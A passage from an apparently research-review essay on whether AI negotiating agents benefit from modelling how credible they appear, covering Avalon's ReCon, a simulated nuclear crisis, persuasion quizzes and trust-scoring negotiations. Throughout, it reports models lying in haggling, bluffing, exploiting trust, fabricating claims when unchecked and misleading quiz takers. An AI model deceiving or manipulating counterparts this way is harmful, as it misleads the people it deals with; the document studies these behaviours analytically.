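Agents that looked more credible weren't always more honest. In price haggling, the added steps raised GPT-4.1's lies from 38 to 62 per 100 messages, yet its reputation score also rose, from 57.2 to 58.3. The reputation judge, like an ordinary counterpart, doesn't see the private instructions, so it can't detect a lie that fits the rest of the conversation. The extra lies didn't obviously help GPT-4.1, whose share fell from 52.0% to 46.4%, though its opponents had the added steps too.

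The steps helped most when agents had to find a deal that suited both sides. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, the steps significantly increased the total surplus for six of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 80% to 90% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of students. In the property sale, where the agents could only divide a fixed sum, GPT-5's share against the students was 62.4% with the steps and 58.1% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

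The overall winner of the MIT competition, "NegoMate", prepared in much the same way. It was instructed to reason step by step about its role and goals, the value of each issue, its acceptable prices, the counterpart's likely priorities, what each side knew that the other didn't, and which strategy to use. The instructions also included safeguards to stop counterparts from extracting this reasoning. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and did better than 93% of agents at claiming value. It also left a better impression than 97% of them, although none of the preparation that Vaccaro and colleagues describe concerned how it came across.

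## Does reasoning about how it is seen improve an agent's play?

NegoMate and the planning steps in *PieArena* directed an agent's attention to what its counterpart wanted. An agent can also ask what the counterpart thinks of it. To test whether this helps, researchers have to add or remove that question while keeping the rest of the agent the same. One experiment tried this in the board game Avalon.

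In the version it used, six players each have a secret role. The two evil players, Morgana and the Assassin, know each other. On the good side, Merlin knows who they are. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. The two loyal servants don't know anyone else's role. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, the players discuss it, and a majority must approve the team. Good members have to support the quest, but a single evil member can secretly make it fail. The good side needs three successes in five quests, and even then it loses if the Assassin correctly names Merlin.

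Merlin wants the good players to act on his advice, but if he seems to know too much, the Assassin will work out who he is. Because the same sentence can help him with one listener and hurt him with another, he needs more than a single estimate of how trustworthy he sounds.

### Checking a statement before making it

Language models could handle this very badly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, describe a model that played Merlin and objected to a proposed team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team included an evil player. They devised a procedure called ReCon, short for Recursive Contemplation, which takes a model through five steps whenever it speaks:

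1. It guesses the other players' roles from the game so far.
2. It thinks privately about the situation.
3. It drafts a statement.
4. It considers how players in each of the other roles, good and evil, would interpret the draft, and whether the draft gives away its own role.
5. It revises its thoughts and the draft, and then speaks.

The fourth step produces a second-order belief. A player's role determines whose side it is on, so the model is estimating how others will judge its intentions, and that judgment is one part of its perceived credibility. ReCon keeps its guesses about other players' roles from one turn to the next but makes this estimate again for each statement.

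Wang and colleagues first had models use ReCon on the good side. The evil side reasoned step by step before it spoke but had no further help. With OpenAI's models, the good side won the following share of games:

| Good side's method | Games won |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning with GPT-3.5 | 15.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4 | 40.0% |
| ReCon with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 for the revisions | 83.3% |

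The table includes the middle row because ReCon used the stronger GPT-4 for its revisions. Switching to GPT-4 without ReCon raised the win rate by 25 percentage points, while ReCon raised it by 68, so GPT-4 explains only part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of ReCon one at a time. They report that each part raised the win rate in every setting, including one in which Claude 2 played the good side, and that asking how others would see the draft made a notable difference for good players. They tested removing this question separately from removing the whole revision stage, so the benefit doesn't come only from looking at a draft twice. This is the most direct evidence that an agent can play better by reasoning about how others see it.

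This evidence is not very strong, though. The win rates probably rest on few games (15 wins in 18 games would give 83.3%, for example), so the contribution of one step is uncertain. In the fourth step, the model also has to both consider how others would read the draft and look for hints about its own role. A rule such as "before speaking, delete anything that only Merlin could know" might work as well without any estimate of what the Assassin thinks. In one printed example, a model without ReCon gave away its secret despite a warning, so a plain warning doesn't seem to be enough. But the model received that warning before it had written anything, and a leak is easier to spot in a finished draft.

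### A judge with a possible favourite

Wang and colleagues also compared individual statements. They gave different versions of the agent the prompts that good players had received in 20 games, which produced more than 2,300 responses. GPT-4 then chose the better response in each pair on six qualities, including logic, persuasiveness and how well the speaker concealed what it should. It preferred full ReCon to plain step-by-step reasoning on all six. ReCon scored lower on all six when Wang and colleagues removed the question about how others would see the draft.

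These comparisons are weaker evidence than the win rates. GPT-4, the judge, also wrote ReCon's revisions in the standard setup, so it may have been comparing its own writing with GPT-3.5's. It also judged how persuasive a statement seemed, not whether it changed any player's vote.

Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of ReCon that skipped the private thinking before the draft. In that version, the model was judged worse at concealing its role when it asked how others would see the draft. They conclude that the model needs both stages to hide information well. Their explanation of how ReCon works suggests that private thinking helps because the model can reason about its secrets without putting them in its statement. A model that has to consider what the Assassin might suspect, but can't do so privately, may mention what it should hide.

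### When both sides do it

ReCon's results also depended on whether the other side used it. When both sides used it, the evil side won 70.6% of games. (The figure printed for the good side is 19.4%, so the two don't add up to 100%.) When neither side used it, the evil side won 85%. Wang and colleagues infer from this that ReCon helps players trying to detect deception more than those trying to deceive.

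When the good side used ReCon, an evil side without it won only about 17% of games, but an evil side that also used it won about 71%. Most of the good side's gain was therefore an advantage over opponents who lacked the method.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues study a more general version of this problem, in which agents model other agents modelling them. They call the number of layers of such beliefs an agent can handle its "depth of mentalising". A van seller that considers only what the buyer wants has less depth than one that also considers what she thinks of the seller. An agent with limited depth is vulnerable to manipulation by a deeper one, and Alon and colleagues argue that it can't solve this directly because the limit is built into the way it models others.

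The proposed defence checks whether the counterpart's behaviour still fits any explanation the agent can consider, so the agent doesn't need to reason more deeply. If nothing fits, the agent concludes that something is wrong, stops acting on its usual beliefs, and switches to a policy that threatens to leave a deceiver worse off. Similarly, a van buyer who hasn't worked out that the seller is anticipating her doubts could still notice that its answers are always suspiciously convenient, and leave. The seller would then lose the sale even though it had planned carefully around her opinion of it.

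Extra depth of reasoning can also hurt an agent directly. Suppose two players have both chosen rock in the last few rounds of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that considers only its counterpart's habits expects rock again and plays paper. An agent that considers how it is seen may reason that the counterpart expects rock from it and will play paper, so it plays scissors. Scissors wins if the counterpart is thinking about the agent in this way, but loses if the counterpart keeps choosing rock, in which case paper would have won.

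Wang and colleagues describe an Avalon game with a similar mismatch. Morgana proposed a team that included Merlin. Percival knew that one of these two players was Merlin and the other was Morgana, and could have used the proposal to tell them apart, since the real Merlin would never choose Morgana for a quest. An expert human would have seen this at once, but the language model playing Percival did not. The proposal would have been a serious mistake against an expert, but it did Morgana no harm in this game, and avoiding it would have meant giving up a good team for no reason. So an agent that reasons about its image has to predict what its actual counterpart will notice, which may be much less than what a clever observer could infer.

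### Words and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each option a number, such as 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each side also publicly signals what it intends to do, and the signal doesn't have to match its action. Comparing the two measures bluffing, which is hard to do in ordinary bargaining.

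Before choosing, each model writes a reflection and a forecast of its rival's next action. In the reflection, it rates the rival's credibility in two ways: whether its signals match its actions, and whether it has the resolve to follow through on its threats and stated aims. Some games had no deadline before the general limit of 40 turns, while others had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, though half of these ended well before it. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves when counting wins:

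| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average action, open-ended | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Resolve rated highly credible, open-ended | 46% | 43% | 31% |
| Deadline games won | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Resolve rated highly credible, deadline | 47% | 67% | 23% |

Across all the games, GPT-5.2 acted as it had signalled 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Rivals rated the signals of GPT-5.2 and Claude highly credible about half the time, and those of Gemini only 21% of the time.

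### Did Claude build trust in order to use it?

Claude's signals were more reliable when less was at stake, matching 84% of its actions below 200 on the scale. Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of cases between 200 and 500, and in 60% above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it at higher ones. This would be the strategy of the hostile sender in Sobel's theory, who tells the truth at first because a later lie will be worth more.

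The scale may exaggerate the pattern. Payne counts a signal as matched if the action is within 50 points of it. At the bottom of the scale, a model could announce limited sanctions (20), launch artillery and air strikes (60), and still match its signal. From 175 upwards, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, except for the last two, so a model has to choose almost exactly what it announced to match its signal. If Payne applied the same rule at each level, some of the drop in Claude's reliability comes from the spacing of the options. Grouping turns by how extreme the action was also tends to put the turns on which a model exceeded its signal into the higher groups.

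The order of events raises another doubt. In Payne's detailed account of a turn, a model sees its rival's signal only on the next turn, when it can also see what the rival did. Elsewhere, he treats signals as communication within the turn. If the detailed account is right, a false signal can't mislead a rival about the action it accompanies. It can only affect how the rival interprets later signals and threats, so Claude could not have used the trust it had earned in the most obvious way, by reassuring a rival just before attacking.

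Payne also quotes a passage that he says shows Claude acknowledging the strategy. Claude had signalled 175 and chosen 850, a threat to destroy major cities. It explained that its military situation was catastrophic and that giving up territory would damage its position worldwide. It didn't mention having earned its rival's trust. Claude made this jump on turn 40, the last possible turn, when it had no future credibility to protect. A fixed rule to "keep your word until the final turn" would produce the same behaviour.

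### Trusted to hold back

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Payne attributes the losses to the wrong kind of credibility. GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted with restraint, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely.

As evidence, he notes that rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 51% of the time, more often than any other model's. But that figure combines both kinds of game. It was 43% in the open-ended games, which GPT-5.2 lost, slightly below Claude's figure. In the deadline games, most of which GPT-5.2 won, it was 67%. GPT-5.2 therefore got its highest ratings when it was acting on its threats rather than holding back.

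In one open-ended game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered" because it had twice bluffed about nuclear weapons and had repeatedly done less than it announced. Rivals' comments suggest that they trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint but didn't believe its threats. Both beliefs encouraged them to attack, even though the first would count as high credibility and the second as low.

The rules of the game also offer a simpler explanation for the losses. On each turn, the side that acts more aggressively usually gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ends the game. GPT-5.2's average action in open-ended games was far less aggressive than Claude's, so it would probably have lost ground even to a rival that escalated without considering its own credibility. But aggression wasn't the only thing that mattered, since Gemini was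 almost as aggressive as Claude and won only one of its four open-ended games.

Credible threats could also achieve little in this simulation. Payne found 285 clear threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival took a less aggressive action on the next turn after only 27% of them, and the rate was about the same for Claude and GPT-5.2, even though their records differed. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, however badly it was losing. A threat works only if the counterpart is willing to give way, so an agent that accurately judged how its threats looked would have gained less here than in a negotiation with someone prepared to compromise.

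### The surprise attack

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a deadline made defeat certain. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it mostly acted with restraint. On turn 18 it signalled 350, a nuclear threat, but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled 725, a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and chose that action. A simulated accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it signalled and had predicted a conventional attack.

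Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, although he also says the pattern may not have been intentional. In the reasons he prints from that turn, GPT-5.2 discusses the approaching deadline, the territory it was losing and the attack it expected from Gemini. It doesn't say that Gemini would dismiss its signal as another bluff. The signal was also true, since it matched the action GPT-5.2 chose.

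So GPT-5.2 may have benefited from its rival's opinion of it without taking that opinion into account. A model that became more aggressive whenever time was running out would have surprised Gemini in the same way. As with the prewritten small talk, an agent can benefit from how it is seen without considering it, but here the agent could reason at length and was instructed to think about how well its rival judged it.

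### Accidents that changed how a model looked

The clearest reasoning about perceived credibility followed accidents. Whenever a model chose an option of 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. Only that model learned that the change was an accident. Its rival saw the action and could easily take it as deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

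An accident can make an agent appear to intend something it doesn't. For example, a typing error in a van seller's advertisement might make the seller look desperate to sell. To respond well, the seller would need to notice the buyer's mistaken impression and decide whether to correct or exploit it.

Some models reasoned this way. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, reasoned that an accident had made it look "more risk-prone than I actually am" and planned to exploit that impression. Claude, by contrast, reasoned that one of its own accidents might have exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

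Gemini's written reasoning includes everything a credibility model should provide: an estimate of the rival's opinion, a recognition that the opinion is wrong, and a plan based on the difference. This reasoning may not reflect what actually drove the choice. But Gemini probably wasn't just repeating the task's wording, because the instructions Payne describes didn't ask how an accident had changed the rival's view.

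But the passages don't show that such reasoning helped, or even that Gemini was right about what its rival concluded. Payne's records could help to check whether it was right, because the rival rated Gemini's credibility on every turn, and those ratings should have changed after an accident if so. The accuracy figures he reports measure only how well each model predicted its rival's next action. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. A model could predict actions well while misjudging its rival's opinion of it, or the reverse.

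### What the instructions supplied

Payne describes the models' strategic assessments as unprompted, but he required each model to assess its rival's honesty and resolve on every turn. He also asked how well the rival predicted "MY moves" and assessed "MY credibility". These questions aren't directly about what the rival thinks of the model, but they make that subject hard to overlook. The scenarios also drew attention to it. In one, the model was told that allies were watching for signs of weakness and that backing down would damage its credibility.

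Some of the content also came from the leaders' biographies. Payne told the models that one leader, Premier Beta, was unpredictable, dramatic and cunning, and was known for keeping adversaries guessing. Gemini later wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Claude, playing Beta against a copy of itself, wrote on the first turn that its unpredictable reputation would keep the rival guessing. It had not yet done anything that could have earned that reputation, so it was taking the rival's opinion of it from the briefing rather than estimating what this rival had learned.

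All three models played both leaders, but they differed in how often they presented unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini did so on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. The biography therefore doesn't fully explain how often a model did this. Each model seems to have used the description of a leader's image differently.

A more serious limitation is that every model completed the reflection on every turn of every game, so Payne can compare a model's reasoning with its actions but can't compare its results with and without the reasoning. Wang and colleagues' experiment was less ambitious and used much weaker models, but it comes closer to showing whether such reasoning helps, because they removed the reasoning and counted the wins.

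Payne's simulation would suit a test comparing agents given a true estimate of their credibility, a false one or none. Each model already rates its rival's credibility in writing, so an experimenter could show the rival either that rating or a false one. In a third group of games, agents could receive no rating and answer equally demanding questions about the military position instead of those about credibility.

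The test would also need many more games. Payne acknowledges that 21 are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and some of his comparisons rest on a single game. He argues that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude trusted each other's signals and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without a decisive winner. Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the different stories.

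### Knowing how one looks and acting on it

An agent can accurately judge how it is seen and still lose. On turn 10 of an open-ended game against Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival was probably watching its signals for hesitation and "interpreting restraint as weakness". This described Claude's behavior well, but GPT-5.2 continued to show restraint and lost.

Claude misunderstood why GPT-5.2 kept making threats that it didn't carry out. On turn 10 of a game in one of the same two scenarios, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 must have "poor self-awareness of their own credibility erosion", since otherwise it would have stopped. If its written reasoning is any guide, GPT-5.2 had an accurate view of its own credibility and acted against it. A researcher who saw only the moves could easily have made the same mistake.

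Improving GPT-5.2's estimate of its credibility would probably not have helped in that game, because the estimate was already good enough. The model needed to use the estimate differently. ReCon addresses this problem by adding a separate revision step, in which the model must rewrite its statement after considering how others will see it. Payne's procedure also puts reflection before the decision, and it requires the model to explain how its action relates to its forecast of the rival. But it doesn't require the model to change anything in response to how it thinks others see it.

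Still, it may be wrong to call GPT-5.2's restraint a failure. Payne suggests that its training, in which people rewarded answers they judged helpful and harmless, gave it a preference for avoiding escalation, though he can't test this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, GPT-5.2 may have understood that restraint made it look weak and held back anyway, just as an honest van seller may know that an invented offer would impress the buyer and still not make one up. A researcher has to know what an agent is trying to achieve to decide whether it has used its credibility model badly. Payne assumed that a leader would aim for the security of its state, but he notes that the simulation never stated this goal.

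## Does an agent need a lasting self-image across encounters?

An agent that estimates how credible it looks during a negotiation can discard that estimate at the end. Whether it loses anything by doing so depends on who else remembers the negotiation. Suppose the van seller now sells a van every week.

If a selling agent meets each buyer only once and buyers never tell each other about it, the agent needs to remember only the current conversation. A buyer may still arrive with an opinion of the agent, as people did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party. But that opinion doesn't come from the agent's earlier sales, so remembering them wouldn't help the agent guess it.

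If the same buyer comes back, the seller has to remember what it told her. In the earlier example, a buyer who begins 90% sure that the seller is honest believes two claims about rival offers and ignores the third. The seller can avoid wasting that third claim by keeping a tally of the claims it has made to her. It doesn't have to store her opinion of the seller. The tally also helps an honest seller, since it shows when a real offer needs written proof.

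If buyers share information, a separate tally for each buyer isn't enough. Two buyers who have each heard one claim may warn a third, so the seller needs a total for the whole group. But a single total is a mistake if the buyers don't talk, because the seller would give up on a claim that a newcomer would have believed.

An operator can also give an agent a new name or wipe its memory, so that the agent and its counterparts no longer remember the same things. If dealers caught the seller bluffing last month and it now trades under a new name, a lasting self-image would lead it to expect doubts that nobody has. If it keeps its name but loses its memory, the dealers still distrust it, and it needs a copy of its record from elsewhere to know why.

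| Situation | Who remembers the agent | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting with a stranger | Nobody who matters later | The current conversation |
| Several meetings with one counterpart | That counterpart | What it told her and what she found out |
| Many counterparts who share information | The whole group, or a platform | Its record with the group, or access to it |
| New name, old memory | Nobody who sees only the new name | To know that the old record no longer counts |
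| Old name, wiped memory | Everyone it dealt with | A copy of its record from outside |

Easy renaming also harms sellers who never do it. In the group of 90 honest sellers and 10 opportunists, suppose each opportunist uses seven names in a year while each honest seller keeps one. Buyers then meet 160 names, so the probability that an unfamiliar name belongs to an honest seller is 90/160, or 0.56. That is just below the 0.57 at which a buyer starts to believe a claim about a rival offer, so she ignores such claims from every newcomer. An honest seller would gain more here from a name it can't change than from a better memory.

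### Fifty rounds with the same partner

In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people deal with the same program many times. The programs were older learning algorithms, not language models. They played 50-round games with people, and both sides could send a message before each move.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 60 points, and if both defected, each got 20. A player who defected against a cooperator got 100, a gain of 40 over cooperating, and the other got nothing. If the program defected in the next round, the player got at most 20 instead of 60, which cancelled the gain. A program needs to remember only one round to retaliate like this.

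Oudah and colleagues compared two programs, S# and EEE#, in four such games with 96 people. After a partner exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, and EEE# did so 27% of the time. Each program had four versions that differed in how they spoke. One followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, one was insulting, one stated plain facts, and one said nothing.

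Events inside the program triggered its messages. When it punished a defection, for example, it sent a line that the researchers had written for that event. One listed event was the program rejecting a proposal because it distrusted its partner, but the list had no event for the partner distrusting the program.

S# earned more than EEE# in all three manners that used words, and its partners earned less. But when S# used the Carnegie or factual manner, people rated its character about as highly as EEE#'s and were about as keen to play with it again. People cooperated less with the silent manner than with any other, including the insulting one.

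In a second study with 48 people, Oudah and colleagues removed the program's ability to state its plans and understand its partner's proposals. The full version won more cooperation, earned more and got better ratings than the versions without this ability. The program's messages came from the same internal state as its moves, so its threats and offers tended to match what it then did, and its partner had 50 rounds to notice this. That consistency probably explains some of the program's success, although the study didn't test it separately. An agent can earn trust by doing what it says, without storing an estimate of how much trust it has earned.

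### Ten questions from the same persuader

Keeping one's word is harder for an agent instructed to mislead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, while a persuader argued for one of the answers in a chat. On about half the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

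Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, succeeded in persuading people on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. But its lead shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about four on the tenth. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek-V3 began about seven points above the earlier human persuaders and ended about level with them. The human persuaders' success rate didn't change significantly.

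| Persuader | Change per question when arguing for the wrong answer | Change per question when arguing for the right answer | Success before and after a failed deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points | −0.45 | 72.6%, then 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.29 | −0.43 | 67.0%, then 57.4% |
| Humans | −0.03 | +0.24 | 60.0%, then 59.1% |

A deception counted as failed if the persuader argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Only the models' declines with wrong answers and their drops after a failed deception were statistically significant.

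Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the models' arguments after seeing evidence that the models were unreliable. People may instead have tired of the models' style, since another model counted more repeated turns of phrase in the models' messages than in those written by people. Repetition should have weakened true arguments as much as false ones, which favours the first explanation. But the comparison is imperfect, because quiz takers working alone got about 70% of the answers right, and many would have chosen the right answer even if they had stopped trusting the persuader. Liu and colleagues also hadn't planned these analyses in advance.

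The models lost ground even though each had the full transcript of every earlier question and could have used it to detect that the quiz taker had caught it out. A transcript contains the evidence an agent would need to model its own credibility, but the agent may not use it.

It is also unclear how much a credibility model could have helped. A persuader that detected it had lost someone's trust might have told the truth for a few questions, but the experiment's design determined when it had to mislead. It might have admitted a mistake, but its instructions ruled out disclaimers and apologies and required it to always pretend to be helping. The quiz took place in one sitting, so the result doesn't show what people would remember about a persuader a month later.

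### Negotiating with a memory of the others

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* compared negotiating agents with and without a memory of earlier encounters. The same five parties negotiated over 20 projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. One or two of the other four bargained hard, holding out for more than the minimum they could accept.

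No transcript carried over from one game to the next. In the versions with memory, each party kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party. Some of these parties received only the scores, while others also received instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table gives the share of games that ended in a deal when the models chose their own criteria for trust:

| Model and group | No memory | Scores only | Scores with instructions |
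|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

The scores alone never raised the rate of agreement significantly, even though the parties were good at spotting the saboteur. In groups with two hard bargainers, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. Instructions helped Grok a great deal when the scores were informative, but the same instructions with random scores didn't change agreement significantly.

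The researchers also gave Grok's parties the instructions along with scores that other Grok parties had formed without them. In the group with one hard bargainer, this change alone raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the parties had worked out their scores. The memory had been accurate enough, but the parties hadn't used it well. Many negotiations failed because an honest hard bargainer voted with the saboteur against an acceptable deal, seldom noticing that its own vote would decide the outcome. A stored self-image could go unused in the same way, much as GPT-5.2 in Payne's crisis simulation described how its restraint looked but continued as before.

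No party kept a record of how much the others trusted it, although their trust affected its success. Even when an offer was good enough for them, parties were on average 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a proposer they trusted than from one they distrusted.

The agents sometimes distrusted the wrong party. When Gemini scored the others with a fixed list of criteria and then voted on an offer from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer, not the saboteur. Those bargainers entered each new game with no information about how much the others distrusted them. With a lasting self-image, one of them might have explained its demands or let a trusted party make the proposal. The framework already includes the number such an agent would need, the average of the other parties' scores for it, but the researchers didn't test the effect of revealing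 that number. They also kept every party's identity fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the saboteur could return under a new name.

### Looking up a rating

On a platform with public ratings, an agent can look up something close to its reputation. One of the scoring methods in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* adapts an older formula of this kind, the beta reputation system. In its basic form, a party with r good reports and s bad ones gets the score

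(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5, and a seller with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 0.75. The version in the study also multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 after each game. If the seller now gets one bad report, its earlier reports count as 7.2 good and 1.8 bad, and its score falls to 8.2/12, or 0.68. Twenty games later, that bad report has 12% of its original weight.

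An agent that reads its score loses little if its memory of past sales is wiped. The score may even be a better guide to its credibility than its memory. A seller that remembered an old bluff might keep apologising for it after the platform had almost stopped counting it.

In the study, the language models only reported good and bad conduct, and the formula turned the reports into scores. Parties that used the formula did about as well as parties that judged trust in other ways, with no significant difference in 15 of 16 comparisons. So a simple calculation outside the model can do the scoring.

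However, a rating doesn't show how each buyer interprets it. One may see 0.75 as a good score and another as a warning. A single score also doesn't show whether buyers doubt the seller's honesty or its knowledge of vans.

### A buyer who can pay to check

A buyer who can check a claim relies less on the seller's reputation. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this situation with a game called MixTalk. One language model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about something, such as a used car, and chooses which to mention. Another, the receiver, can pay to check some of the claims and must then estimate all the facts. Half of the facts are impossible to check.

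In the used-car version with 12 facts, the buyer can check things like the title and the completeness of the service record, but not how gently the previous owner drove or how reliable the car will be. Each fact has a value from 0 to 4, and she can make two to four checks. The seller wants her to overestimate some of these values. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the seller's claims, the seller loses its entire reward for persuasion.

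Suppose an honest description would earn the seller a reward of 0.5, and overstating the service record would raise this to 0.6 if the buyer doesn't check it. If she checks it with probability q, the lie earns 0.6(1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.5 only if q is below 1/6. If she checks three of the six checkable facts at random, q is 1/2, so lying earns less on average than honesty, whatever she thinks of the seller. The seller needs to know roughly how many checks she can make, which the rules of the game state.

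The penalty has the same effect immediately that a damaged reputation would have over several sales. Mahmud and colleagues tested its importance by changing the rules for one pair of models, with Grok-4.1-Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims carried no penalty, Grok made many more false claims. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate in that version and least accurate when it couldn't check.

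The seller's credibility still matters when the buyer can check some claims, because she has to judge the rest. She can do this partly by relying on the claims she has checked. In the used-car version, a complete service record tends to go with a reliable car, so a confirmed record supports the seller's promise of reliability even if the buyer doesn't trust the seller. But GPT-5-mini also rejected true claims more often than the other receivers did. With such a buyer, an honest seller could lose a sale because of undeserved doubt, and might benefit from noticing that doubt and offering evidence the buyer can check.

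Mahmud and colleagues also gave Grok a memory of earlier games when it played the receiver. They added statistics to its instructions on how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and how many checks they had made. In games with 24 facts, Grok's average result improved by 6.5%, mostly because it spent less on checking. The statistics gave Grok information from earlier games but included nothing about how other agents saw it.

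### How well people know what others think of them

Human negotiators offer another test of whether bargaining requires an accurate self-image. They carry from one meeting to the next an idea of how they come across, but research suggests that this idea is often wrong.

Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies with 569 people. They argue that people judge how others see them mainly from how they see themselves, not from the reactions they get. They also found that people know how others see them in general better than they know how a particular person does, and that people overestimate how similar others' opinions of them are. An agent selling a van with one stored self-image could make the same mistake by assuming that every buyer sees it as last week's dealer did.

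*Pushing in the Dark* (Ames and Wazlawek, 2014) examines bargaining directly. According to Columbia Business School, it includes four studies, three of them with business students on negotiation courses. When people negotiated in pairs, how assertive they thought they had been was only modestly related to how assertive their counterparts found them. Fortune (2014) reports that 56% of those whose counterparts found them too pushy thought they had got it right or been too soft, while 57% of those seen as pushovers thought they had been assertive enough or had pushed too hard.

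Many negotiators whose counterparts thought they had struck the right balance wrongly believed they had gone too far. According to Science 2.0's account of the research, these negotiators were more likely to try to repair the relationship, sometimes by accepting a less valuable deal the next time. If they had forgotten the first negotiation, they would have had no reason to attempt a repair.

Counterparts can cause this mistake on purpose. Ames told The Muse that a negotiator may take a gasp or a look of disbelief as a judgment on their character when the other person is acting. The same trick would do lasting harm to an agent with a lasting self-image. A buyer who pretended to be shocked by a fair price could make the seller timid with her the next time, and perhaps with other buyers. A plain record that she objected to $7,000 would be safer, because the seller could later compare her reaction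 with what other buyers had paid.

Some of the reasons for these errors may not apply to AI agents. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (Boothby, Cooney and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people miss signs that others like them partly because they are busy planning what to say next. An agent with a transcript can look for those signs afterward. *How to Seem Telepathic* reports that people also misjudge what others think of them partly because they see themselves in much finer detail than an observer does. Thinking about themselves in broader terms helped them more than imagining the other person's perspective. An agent that remembers every concession it considered could share this weakness, because it has far more detail about itself than its counterpart saw.

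People who know little about how others see them still make deals every day, so competent bargaining doesn't require an accurate self-image. These studies don't show that an agent could do without any self-image, because the people in them all had one. They do suggest that an agent should store a conclusion about its image only if it can correct that conclusion.

### When only scattered reactions reveal an opinion

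A lasting self-image would be most useful to an agent whose counterparts discuss it out of its sight. Suppose the van seller deals with a circle of dealers who talk privately and publish no ratings. The seller thinks there is a 10% chance that they have warned each other about it. Dealers who have heard a warning ask for written proof of a rival offer 60% of the time, compared with 30% for other dealers.

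One request for proof raises the probability of a warning only from 10% to 18%, and a seller that discards its estimate after every sale never gets above 18%. But if four of the last five dealers asked for proof, the probability is about 50%, and the seller should start bringing documents. The seller couldn't learn this from a record of its own conduct, because a rumour can spread without any new bluff, or even be false.

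The seller could reach the same conclusion from a tally showing that four out of five dealers had asked for proof. So even here it has to remember how others reacted, but doesn't strictly need to store an opinion about itself. The tally becomes awkward when the signs differ in kind. One dealer asks for proof, another takes two days to reply, and a third drops the friendly tone he used last month. A single running estimate of how the dealers see the seller can combine these signs. The seller should keep a separate estimate for private buyers, who have never heard the dealers' gossip.

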